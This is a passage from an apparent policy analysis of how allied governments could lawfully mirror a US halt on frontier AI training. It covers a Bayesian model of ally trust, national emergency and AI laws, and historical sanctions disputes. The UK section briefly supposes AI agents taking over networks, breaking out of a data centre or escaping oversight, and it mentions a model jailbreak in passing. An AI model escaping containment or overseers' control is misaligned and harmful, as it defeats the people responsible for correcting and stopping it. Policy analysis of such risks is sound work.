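If the order binds American laboratories, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is sincere:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 82%

If it exempts them, the chance is:

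(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 = 11%

The ally's p is the average of 2.4% and 0.2%, weighted by these beliefs. The benefit of mirroring is p multiplied by d (5%) and L (€10,000bn).

| What the ally knows | Chance that the order is sincere | p | Benefit of mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that an order exists | 50% | 1.3% | €6.5bn |
| The order binds American laboratories | 82% | 2.0% | €10bn |
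| The order exempts American laboratories | 11% | 0.44% | €2.2bn |
| The order is certainly sincere | 100% | 2.4% | €12bn |

An exemption for home firms therefore removes more than three-quarters of the benefit that the ally would otherwise see in mirroring. An ally whose costs lie between €2.2bn and €10bn, for example because the halt is short, would mirror the order without the exemption but refuse with it. The baseline ally, whose costs are €20bn, would refuse even if it trusted Washington completely, so suspicion is sometimes an excuse for a refusal that has other causes.

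Two of the invented probabilities may be too low. A protectionist government that expected its allies to mirror the order would lose little by binding its own laboratories, since all the laboratories would stop together and keep their ranking. If it would do so with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, seeing American laboratories bound raises the ally's belief that the order is sincere only to 60%. A sincere government may also have the legal power to restrict only foreigners, as perhaps happened in June. If it would exempt its own laboratories with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, an exemption lowers the ally's belief only to 43%. A law that let Washington stop American laboratories would therefore make its orders easier for allies to interpret, because Washington could no longer claim that export controls were its only legal tool.

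Suspicion can add to the political cost of mirroring (K) as well as affect the benefit. Lescure told Reuters that the Americans want to hold everyone else back, so he would find it embarrassing to defend a French order that did so.

### The steel tariffs of 2018

The ally's starting figure of 50% depends on its experience of earlier American claims. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Temporary exemptions for Canada, Mexico and the European Union ended on 1 June, and the tariffs then applied to some of America's closest allies. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, said it was "inconceivable" that Canada could be a threat to American security.

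The evidence for a security motive was mixed. The defence secretary, James Mattis, agreed that unfairly traded imports harmed national security, but he also wrote that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel production and that he was worried about the effect on allies. Trump himself undermined the argument by giving reasons that had little to do with the supply of steel for the military. In March he wrote that the tariffs would come off only with a new North American trade agreement, and in June that they were a response to Canada's tariffs on dairy products.

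Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and China each challenged the tariffs at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in December 2022 its panels ruled in favour of all four. The United States had relied on an exception for security measures taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The panels found that no such emergency existed. They also rejected the claim that a government can decide for itself when the exception applies, but did not rule on whether the United States was sincere. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions, then appealed to a WTO body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

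An ally that remembers the steel dispute might start with a belief of 20% instead of 50%. If the order binds American laboratories, that belief rises to 53% instead of 82%, and the benefit of mirroring is €6.8bn instead of €10bn. The ally would need evidence four times as strong to reach 82%. Nobody can show that the Commission had steel in mind in June 2026, but a warning against discrimination between partners is what one would expect from officials who had spent years on that dispute.

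Allies' suspicion can also be mistaken. In the months before February 2022, the United States warned its allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many French and German officials doubted it, partly because American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had proved false. The warning was right, and the doubters had less time to prepare.

### Telling the motives apart

A few features of a halt order would help an ally judge why the halting state issued it. The last column compares them with the June directive, which is only a rough guide because it was not a halt.

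| Feature | More likely if the fear is real | More likely if the aim is protection | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Home laboratories, including their internal use of models | Foreign firms or users, with exemptions at home | Foreign nationals only |
| Timing | The halting state stops before allies answer | It stops only once they have agreed | Immediate |
| Firms behind the leader | They may continue up to the leader's level | They must stop where they are | Not covered |
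| Evidence | Allied experts can examine the model and the tests | Allies must trust the halting state | Verbal at first, even for Anthropic |
| Restart | A published safety test, applied to everyone on the same day | The halting state decides, and home firms go first | Washington decided, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first |
| Other demands | None | Trade concessions or purchases from home firms | Security commitments from Anthropic |

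Of these features, stopping first is much harder to fake than the others, because a leader that halts alone may lose six months of its lead. A protectionist government can easily publish a safety test or leave trade out of its request, so an ally shouldn't count each of those as separate evidence of good faith. Suppose a sincere government would stop first half the time and a protectionist one only 5% of the time. An ally that initially gave the order a 50% chance of being sincere would be 91% confident after seeing the leader stop first.

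However, failing one of these tests doesn't prove bad faith. Under the weakest-link rule, a sincere government would also want to know, before it halts, that others will halt too. It might keep some evidence secret to avoid teaching criminals how to misuse a model, or exempt its own armed forces because it fears China more than its allies' opinion.

Britain had less need than most allies to guess at motives in June, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. That gave the government some independent basis for judging the jailbreak. Most other allies had to choose between trusting the American government, which had published no evidence, and trusting the company that wanted to sell them the model.

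## Domestic laws that stand in the way

An ally that trusts Washington's evidence still needs a lawful way to stop its own companies. American law doesn't provide one, and some allies forbid their companies to comply with certain foreign orders. The mirroring condition includes this problem in K, the legal and political cost of issuing the order, which was €5bn for the invented ally.

A minister who wants to mirror a halt has to find a statute that allows it, show that the facts meet the statute's trigger and decide which companies to name. The order must be proportionate and survive a challenge in court, and the government may have to compensate the companies. Suppose getting the order through cabinet and parliament costs the invented ally €2bn, and there is a 50% chance that courts will make it pay another €6bn. K is then €2bn + 0.5 × €6bn = €5bn. A clear statute that cut that chance to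 10% would lower K to €2.6bn.

### The European Union

The European Commission's main power over general-purpose models is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

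The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled probably doesn't extend to one that is still in training. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models built solely for scientific research. The Commission could answer that Article 55 makes providers of the riskiest models address risks from development as well as use, and that its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But a company can only withdraw or recall something it has already released. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations, so the Commission may well know about a training run that it has no clear power to stop.

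National governments might be better placed to order a halt. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect that responsibility. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France could therefore try to stop Mistral on security grounds under French law.

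Mistral's lawyers would probably answer a halt order by citing the preamble to the EU's AI Act, according to which member states may not restrict AI development unless the Act expressly authorises it. They could also cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on data retention in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. No court has applied these rules to a halt. In practice, a "European" halt on training would mean separate national orders, each open to these arguments.

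Data protection law has already interrupted AI training in a limited way. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice. The regulator could act because training on personal data counts as data processing. But a developer under such an order can keep training on other data, and a court would be suspicious of a privacy regulator using its powers to prevent a catastrophe unrelated to privacy.

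### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps, including insufficient controls on training and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

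Until Parliament passes something of the kind, ministers could fall back on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including prohibit "specified activities" and confiscate property with or without compensation. They could easily include a ban on training above a given size.

The trigger is harder to meet. An event or situation must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and it must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". The need for regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. A swarm of agents taking over British networks would plainly qualify, because the Act counts disruption of communications as damage to human welfare. A 2% chance of catastrophe at an unknown date is much more doubtful. Government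 lawyers could argue that the dangerous situation is the training itself, already under way, but they would have no precedent, since no government used Part 2 in its first twenty years.

Emergency regulations also expire quickly. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval. Ministers can make new ones, but a six-month halt would need six or seven sets, each approved by both Houses. Anyone who defied them would face at most three months in prison.

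The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was still considering at the end of November, would add a more targeted power. According to the March 2026 version of the government's policy paper *Power to direct regulated entities*, a minister could direct operators of essential services, including data centres, to take or refrain from specified actions. The minister could do this if an actual or threatened compromise of their network and information systems put national security at risk. The minister would normally have to consult the operator first and lay a copy of the direction before Parliament. An operator that disobeyed could be fined up to £17m or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 a day if it persisted.

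If an agent were about to break out of a British data centre, a minister could probably use this power to make the operator shut the machines down. But it would be hard to justify using it to stop a well-contained training run on the grounds that the finished model might be dangerous. Ministers also can't use the power until Parliament passes the bill and they bring this part into force through further legislation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that on 30 November the government was still only planning to pass the bill.

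The House of Lords has since added AI agents to the bill, but not a power to stop them. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. In October the government tabled a further clause that, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

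### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives the government no power to order a halt. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice. The act also obliges businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalties. The government would need a new law to issue a binding order.

An allied government that lacks the power to order a halt could simply ask for one. In February 2020 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe asked Japan's schools to close because of Covid-19, and nearly all of them did, although he had no power to order it. But companies don't always comply. Global-Dining, a restaurant chain, refused a request to close early, and in March 2021 the Tokyo government used a new power to order it to do so. A court ruled in May 2022 that the order was unnecessary and therefore illegal, because it had only days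 left to run when Tokyo issued it. The court rejected the company's claim for 104 yen in damages.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to giving the government the power to halt AI development. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. If the science ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment might therefore have to suspend work until it produced one, but one that followed the rules could keep training even if the ministry was worried. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30m won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

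### Canada

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact AI system if its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

The remaining option is the Emergencies Act of 1988, which covers only urgent, critical and temporary situations that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must also either endanger Canadians beyond a province's ability to cope or seriously threaten the country's security. The cabinet can then declare one of four types of emergency, and the declaration takes effect at once, subject to a vote in Parliament.

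None of the four types of emergency suits an AI halt well. A public welfare emergency, which lasts 90 days, can arise from a "real or imminent" accident, so an AI accident might qualify. But its powers are for evacuating people, requisitioning property and distributing essential goods, so the government might have to requisition a data centre to stop the work inside it. An international emergency, which lasts 60 days, lets the cabinet regulate a whole industry, including how it uses its equipment, but it requires intimidation, coercion or serious violence involving another country. A public order emergency, which lasts 30 days, lets the cabinet forbid the use of specified property, but it requires a threat such as espionage, sabotage or serious political violence. The fourth type is for war.

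The courts have enforced these definitions. On 14 February 2022 the government declared a public order emergency over protests by truckers and their supporters, who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It revoked the declaration nine days later. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled the declaration unreasonable and unlawful because police and provinces could have dealt with the protests under existing laws, and because the evidence of economic damage didn't amount to a threat of serious violence as the Act defines it. The court also found that the emergency measures had violated freedom of expression and, by making banks share customers' details, the protection against unreasonable searches.

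A judge-led inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test, but the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against the government in January 2026. Because Canada has no AI law, a Canadian cabinet asked to mirror an American halt would find it easier to show that no other law was adequate. Showing that the danger fitted any of the Act's definitions would be harder, particularly if the evidence were a forecast.

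### The powers compared

The table assumes that Washington asked its allies to mirror a halt on 7 December 2026. It uses the Acts as passed and the British government's March description of its bill. The dates for slower powers are rough estimates.

| Power | Trigger | Reach over training | Duration | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Doubtful before release | No fixed limit | Early 2027, after an evaluation |
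| UK: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Serious emergency, under way or about to occur | Yes, if the danger meets the trigger | 30 days, renewable | 7 December 2026 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Compromise of a regulated system, or the threat of one, that endangers national security | Indirect, through data centres | Until the minister revokes it | 2027, once in force |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | None | Advice only | – | 2027, under a new law |
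| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Violation of the Act | Only where the developer breaks a safety duty | Until the developer complies | Early 2027, after an investigation |
| Canada: Emergencies Act | National emergency of a defined type | Indirect, by controlling property | 30 to 90 days, renewable | 7 December 2026 |

Only the two emergency laws could take effect on the day of the request, and neither was written for AI. The laws written for AI are designed for cases where a regulator has time to investigate and the developer has broken a rule. A halt based on a forecast fits neither kind of law, because the danger may not be imminent and the companies may have done nothing wrong.

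Governments could write laws better suited to a halt order. In November, officials in California proposed a power to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately and end once the danger had passed, and developers could ask a court to suspend it. But the proposal isn't binding, and it might not cover a halt based on a long-range forecast.

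### Choosing the companies and justifying the order

The order must also cover the right companies. If France addresses only Mistral, it invites a complaint of unequal treatment, but if it covers everyone above a compute threshold, it may catch a weather service or a university. An order to data centres is easy to enforce but could also stop their other customers' work. Germany's constitution also requires a law that restricts basic rights to apply generally and not only to a single case.

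European courts then ask whether the measure is proportionate. It must have a legitimate aim and be capable of helping to achieve it, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and the burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. Preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim, so the company's lawyers would concentrate on the other three requirements.

If the hypothetical ally's halt would remove only a twentieth of the risk, a company might argue that the order wrecks its business for almost no benefit. Courts have rejected similar arguments about climate change. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut emissions faster because every country must do its part, even though the Netherlands produces well under 1% of the world's emissions. But each country's emissions add to the total harm, so the comparison helps the government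 less if the danger from AI depends on the least careful country.

The company could also propose milder measures, such as inspectors in the laboratory, a ban on connecting the model to the internet, or a cap at the leading American developer's level. The government would need evidence that these would fail, and it would be in a difficult position if that evidence was secret and came from Washington.

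An ally's courts could strike down a mirrored halt order if the government could not show evidence for it, as happened with EU sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 the United Nations put him on a list of people it suspected of supporting terrorists, and the EU mirrored the listing by freezing his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The European Commission listed him again with a short summary of reasons, and the court ruled in 2013 that no evidence supported the allegations. Courts can examine some secret material, but an ally's government would need more than American assurances. It would have a much stronger case if its own testing institute had seen the model.

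### Compensation and claims by foreign investors

Most European allies are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose First Protocol protects property, including that of companies. A state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value, while one that only controls how the owner uses it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, and may not have to pay. A temporary ban on training would probably count as control of use, because the laboratory would keep its chips, models and buildings. An order to delete a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would look much more like a taking.

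The Convention also doesn't generally protect income that a company hopes to earn. After a massacre at a Scottish school in 1996, Britain banned most handguns and paid owners and dealers for their guns and equipment but not for lost business. A dealer, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared the case inadmissible in 2000. This matters for K because most of the €15bn that the invented ally's firms stand to gain (G) is future sales. The compensation would probably be far smaller than G, and would more likely cover idle rented machines and broken contracts than lost sales.

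Countries differ on whether a government must compensate those who lose money because of its orders. Canada's Emergencies Act requires "reasonable compensation" for people who suffer loss because of emergency measures. In February 2016, South Korea responded to a North Korean rocket launch by closing the Kaesong industrial complex in North Korea, where more than 120 South Korean companies had factories. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the closure in January 2022 and found that the constitution did not entitle the companies to compensation, partly because they had known that investing there was risky. A government that had warned about the danger of AI for years might make the same argument against a developer seeking compensation.

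Foreign owners may have an extra remedy, because many investment treaties let them bring claims against a state before international arbitrators, usually for expropriation or unfair treatment. American companies can't bring such claims against Britain, France, Germany or Japan, which have no such treaty with the United States, or against Canada, because the current trade agreement doesn't provide for them between the two countries. The US agreement with South Korea does, but if South Korea invokes its essential security interests, the arbitrators must accept that the security exception applies.

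Investors from elsewhere are a greater worry. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is a partner in a planned data-centre campus near Paris, and France has had an investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates since the 1990s. But arbitrators usually accept non-discriminatory regulation made in good faith. In 2016, for example, a tribunal rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets. A halt that stopped a foreign-owned laboratory but spared a domestically owned one would be much harder to defend.

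### Germany's reactors in 2011

Germany's response to the Fukushima disaster is probably the closest precedent for suddenly halting a domestic industry after an accident abroad. A tsunami struck the Japanese nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Four days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the German states with reactors agreed to shut the seven oldest for three months while experts reviewed their safety. Although nothing had changed in the German reactors, the states issued the orders under a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators stop an operation that could endanger life, health or property.

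RWE obeyed the order to shut down its Biblis nuclear plant in Hesse, but sued. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because the authorities had not given RWE a hearing or properly established that the conditions for a shutdown were met. The Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand that December. E.ON later sued for about €380m and lost in a Hanover court in 2016, partly because it had not challenged its own shutdown orders at the time. Lawyers for an AI developer ordered to halt would therefore probably advise it to sue at once.

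The Biblis ruling came too late to affect the reactors, because in the summer of 2011 parliament had passed a law that closed them permanently and phased out the rest by 2022. The Constitutional Court largely upheld that law but required compensation for some lost production and wasted investment. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4bn in total. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, received €1.4bn and dropped an arbitration claim that had begun at €4.7bn.

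The €6bn payout in the K example is somewhat high, since Germany paid less than half as much after closing reactors permanently. But the companies had to sue for years to get that money, and a small AI developer might go bankrupt before being compensated.

### Whether the obstacles are excuses

A sceptic could say that governments find the law they need once they want to act, and there is plenty of evidence for this. When the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks was preparing to close its furnaces, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, that let ministers direct the running of the plant. In May 2024, two days after riots broke out in New Caledonia, the French government blocked TikTok there, relying on a judge-made doctrine of "exceptional circumstances" instead of a statute.

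| Case | Time from the event to the order | Court's decision | Time from the order to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesong complex, 2016 | 3 days | Lawful | Almost 6 years |
| TikTok in New Caledonia, 2024 | 2 days | Unlawful | Under 11 months |
| German reactors (Biblis), 2011 | 1 week | Unlawful | 23 months |
| Canadian protests, 2022 | Just over 2 weeks | Unlawful | 23 months |

The governments lost three of these four cases, but each decision would have come too late to affect a six-month halt. France's highest administrative court ruled in April 2025 that a prime minister may suspend a social network in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and while no milder measure is available. It found that the TikTok block had no end date. A government could draft an AI halt to meet those conditions.

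These cases are biased because they include only governments that acted. When a minister drops a plan on legal advice, there is no order for a court to review. Courts can also suspend a measure before reaching a final decision, and in Germany a challenge to an administrative order normally suspends it automatically unless the authority requires immediate enforcement. Voters or legislators may also take the powers away afterwards. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that during the pandemic Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 emergency law, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

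Britain's conduct in 2026 supports the sceptic more directly. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding an emergency "kill switch" to the cyber bill because ministers lacked a clear power to order a shutdown. The government refused. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and reports the spokesperson's argument that blocking models at home wouldn't prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. The government saw little benefit in a British halt, so it didn't seek the power to order one. If Washington later requested a halt, ministers would still lack a clear legal power to impose it.

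Ministers sounded more willing the following month, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power and no timetable. Burnham's statement of 30 November added a cabinet committee on AI, and the Prime Minister's Office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Because there are so few laboratories to stop, a prime minister could try asking them to halt. This might work with Google DeepMind if its American parent had already halted, but Mistral has publicly said it won't slow down, so France would probably need an order.

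Setting K to zero can test whether the law is an excuse. The baseline ally would still refuse, because its firms' €15bn gain exceeds the €10bn benefit of mirroring, so if its government blames the constitution, it is hiding its real reason. But if an ally's firms can't catch up, they gain only €6bn from a six-month halt, and mirroring would leave that ally €1bn worse off when K is €5bn. A clear statute that lowered K to €2.6bn would lead it to mirror, so the legal obstacle is real for this ally.

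An ally also has to pass the statute in time. If the same ally needs four months to pass it, its order can cover only the last two months of the halt. The benefit falls to about €3.3bn if it is proportional to time, and the firms' gain falls to €2bn, but K is still €2.6bn. The total cost of €4.6bn now exceeds the benefit, so the ally refuses. It would have agreed if it had passed the law beforehand, perhaps as its part of a bargain with the United States.

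## Three disputes in which the United States pressed allies to follow

In the baseline example R is zero, but a real halting state would probably offer its allies rewards for mirroring and threaten them for refusing. The United States has pressured its allies in at least three comparable disputes, over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline (1981–82), business with Iran (from 2018) and chip-making tools for China (from October 2022). Each time it restricted its own firms and wanted allied firms to stop too. Allied governments refused over the pipeline and Iran, but most large European firms left Iran anyway.

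### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–82

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a 4,650-km pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European firms had contracts to equip the compressor stations that would push the gas along, and the stations' turbines needed American-designed rotors from General Electric. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law that December, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, so General Electric could no longer ship the rotors.

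On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies working under American licences. The legal basis was partly contractual. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) explains that since the early 1950s, American technology contracts had made foreign buyers promise to follow US rules when they sold the technology, or products made with it, to other countries. But he also applied new rules to deals that European firms had already signed.

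The firms had a lot to lose. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), the two main contracts for compressor stations were worth $1.5bn. Nuovo Pignone of Italy was to supply 57 turbines, AEG-Kanis of West Germany 42 and John Brown of Britain 21. The CIA estimated that perhaps several tens of thousands of jobs were involved across four countries, which isn't many, but they were concentrated in depressed industries and regions. AEG-Kanis's parent company was close to bankruptcy and might not have survived the loss of the $265m contract.

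European governments also judged the danger differently. Washington feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas, while the Europeans wanted the gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil. The European Community's *Gas Pipeline* (1982) estimated that Siberian gas would meet less than 4% of the Community's energy consumption even at full flow in 1990. The Community also complained that some subcontractors would lose all their business on the project even though they used no American technology.

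France refused first. Its prime minister's office said in July that it "cannot accept unilateral actions taken by the US", as The Christian Science Monitor's *France defies US embargo on Soviet pipeline* (1982) reported. The French government then ordered French firms, including the local subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser Industries, to honour their contracts. Britain did the same under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade measures that damage British interests. West Germany said it could not stop AEG-Kanis from delivering, and Italy said its firms would honour their contracts, but by early August neither government had ordered any firm to do so.

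Washington responded by cutting off American exports to the firms that delivered. A contemporary report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the orders against Dresser's French subsidiary and against Creusot-Loire, a French company that Washington accused of aiding the shipment. Despite the threat, six of John Brown's turbines left Glasgow on a Soviet freighter on 9 September, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982).

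John Brown could ship those turbines because General Electric had already supplied the rotors. By the CIA's count, 20 American-made rotor sets were in Europe when the ban took effect, and the French firm Alsthom, which could make them under licence, had an order for 40 more. Those 60 sets would have equipped half of the 120 turbines. European governments could order their own firms to deliver but had no power to make General Electric send more parts.

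Allies could counter any appeal to principle by pointing out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. President Carter had restricted those sales after the invasion of Afghanistan, but Reagan lifted the restrictions in April 1981. His administration argued that grain purchases used up Soviet hard currency, while the pipeline would earn it. Peter Rees, the British trade minister, told Parliament that he understood Washington's wish to be "tender" to Midwestern farmers, but that the administration should also consider workers in British exporting companies (Hansard's *United States of America (Sanctions)*).

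West Germany had an extra reason to refuse, dating from twenty years earlier. In October 1962 three of its steel companies had agreed to sell the Soviet Union $28m of pipe for an oil pipeline. The United States obtained an informal NATO resolution against such sales, and the West German government barred the companies from delivering. Britain called the resolution non-binding and kept selling, and Italy decided that it did not cover existing contracts. The Soviet Union completed that pipeline slightly late. West Germany had been like the country in an assurance game that halts while others carry on. Angela Stent of Georgetown University, in a newspaper article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, said the Germans would not again give up business while their competitors and allies went ahead.

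The ban also shifted some business from American firms to their competitors. Caterpillar was going to ship 200 pipelaying machines, but the Soviet Union bought large numbers from the Japanese company Komatsu instead.

Reagan withdrew the measures on 13 November 1982, just under five months after extending them. He said in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods, monitor their lending to the Soviet Union, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. France announced that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to a New York Times summary on the site Ultimate70s (1982). When a reporter asked Reagan whether he had caved in, he replied that the sanctions had "served their purpose". The allies kept the existing contracts that he had tried to stop.

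### Iran and the Blocking Statute, from 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The American sanctions returned in two stages, after 6 August and 4 November. Some were secondary sanctions, which threaten to cut foreign companies off from American customers, banks and dollar payments if they do business with the target. Washington could therefore press European companies to leave Iran without persuading any European government.

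The EU as a whole had little trade at stake. It exported about €11bn of goods to Iran in 2017, compared with roughly €375bn to the United States. But Britain, France and Germany had helped to negotiate the nuclear agreement, and they feared that Iran would abandon it if the promised business disappeared.

The EU's main response was to update its Blocking Statute, a regulation of 1996 that it had first adopted against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. A blocking statute forbids a country's companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/1100* (2018) added the returning Iran sanctions to the list of such laws. The Commission adopted it on 6 June 2018, and it took effect on 7 August. The statute works in four ways:

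- A company must tell the Commission within 30 days if one of the listed laws affects its financial interests.
- It may not comply with a listed law, whether by acting or by failing to act. It can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.
- Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws.
- A company that loses money because of those laws can sue whoever caused the loss and recover damages.

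National authorities and courts apply the statute, as the European Commission's *Guidance Note* (2018) explains. Each country sets its own penalties, and the maximum fine in Germany is €500,000.

Suppose a European company earns €10m a year in Iran and €1bn in the United States, and sees a 5% chance that Washington will shut it out for a year if it stays in Iran. Staying has an expected cost of €50m. Leaving costs €10m in lost profit, plus an expected fine of €50,000 if the company sees a 10% chance of the German maximum of €500,000, so the company leaves. For it to stay, the maximum fine would have to exceed €400m, which could ruin the companies the government was trying to protect from American pressure.

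The French oil company Total was in much the same position. It had agreed in July 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. Eight days after Trump's announcement, it said it would pull out unless it received an American waiver. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10bn of assets in the United States. It had spent less than €40m on the Iranian project. Total left in August 2018, and its Chinese partner, CNPC, which could have taken over its share, pulled out in 2019.

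Maersk, Siemens, Daimler and Peugeot's parent company also stopped or reduced their business with Iran. By 2019 EU exports to the country had fallen by more than half, to about €4.5bn.

Breaches of a blocking statute are hard to prove, because companies remain free to leave a market for business reasons. Iran's Bank Melli sued Telekom Deutschland for ending its phone and internet contracts. In December 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company normally need not give a reason for ending a contract, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying American law, it must prove otherwise. Judges must also weigh the losses the company would suffer by keeping the contract. This could matter a great deal in Telekom's case, because its parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States.

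Britain, France and Germany also tried to remove the need for payments between Europe and Iran. In January 2019 they created INSTEX, a company in Paris that was meant to match European exports to Iran with imports from it. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian carpets, INSTEX would arrange for the French importer to pay the German exporter. A partner body in Iran would arrange for the Iranian medicine buyer to pay the carpet seller, so no money would have to enter or leave Iran.

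The scheme needed Europeans to buy about as much from Iran as they sold to it. Iran's main export was oil, which European refiners had stopped buying because of the sanctions. INSTEX limited itself to goods such as food and medicine and completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical supplies in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in 2023.

European governments didn't adopt the American policy at the time. Britain, France and Germany later acted for a different reason. In August 2025 they started the process that restored United Nations sanctions on Iran the following month, because they said Iran was not keeping its nuclear commitments.

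### Chip-making tools, from October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American companies dominate some types of machine, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron are leading suppliers of other tools. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* points out that the United States needed both countries to restrict equipment that Americans don't make, and to stop their companies from replacing the sales that American companies lost. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the controls could have set China back for a decade with the two countries' cooperation, but China might have recovered within a couple of years without it.

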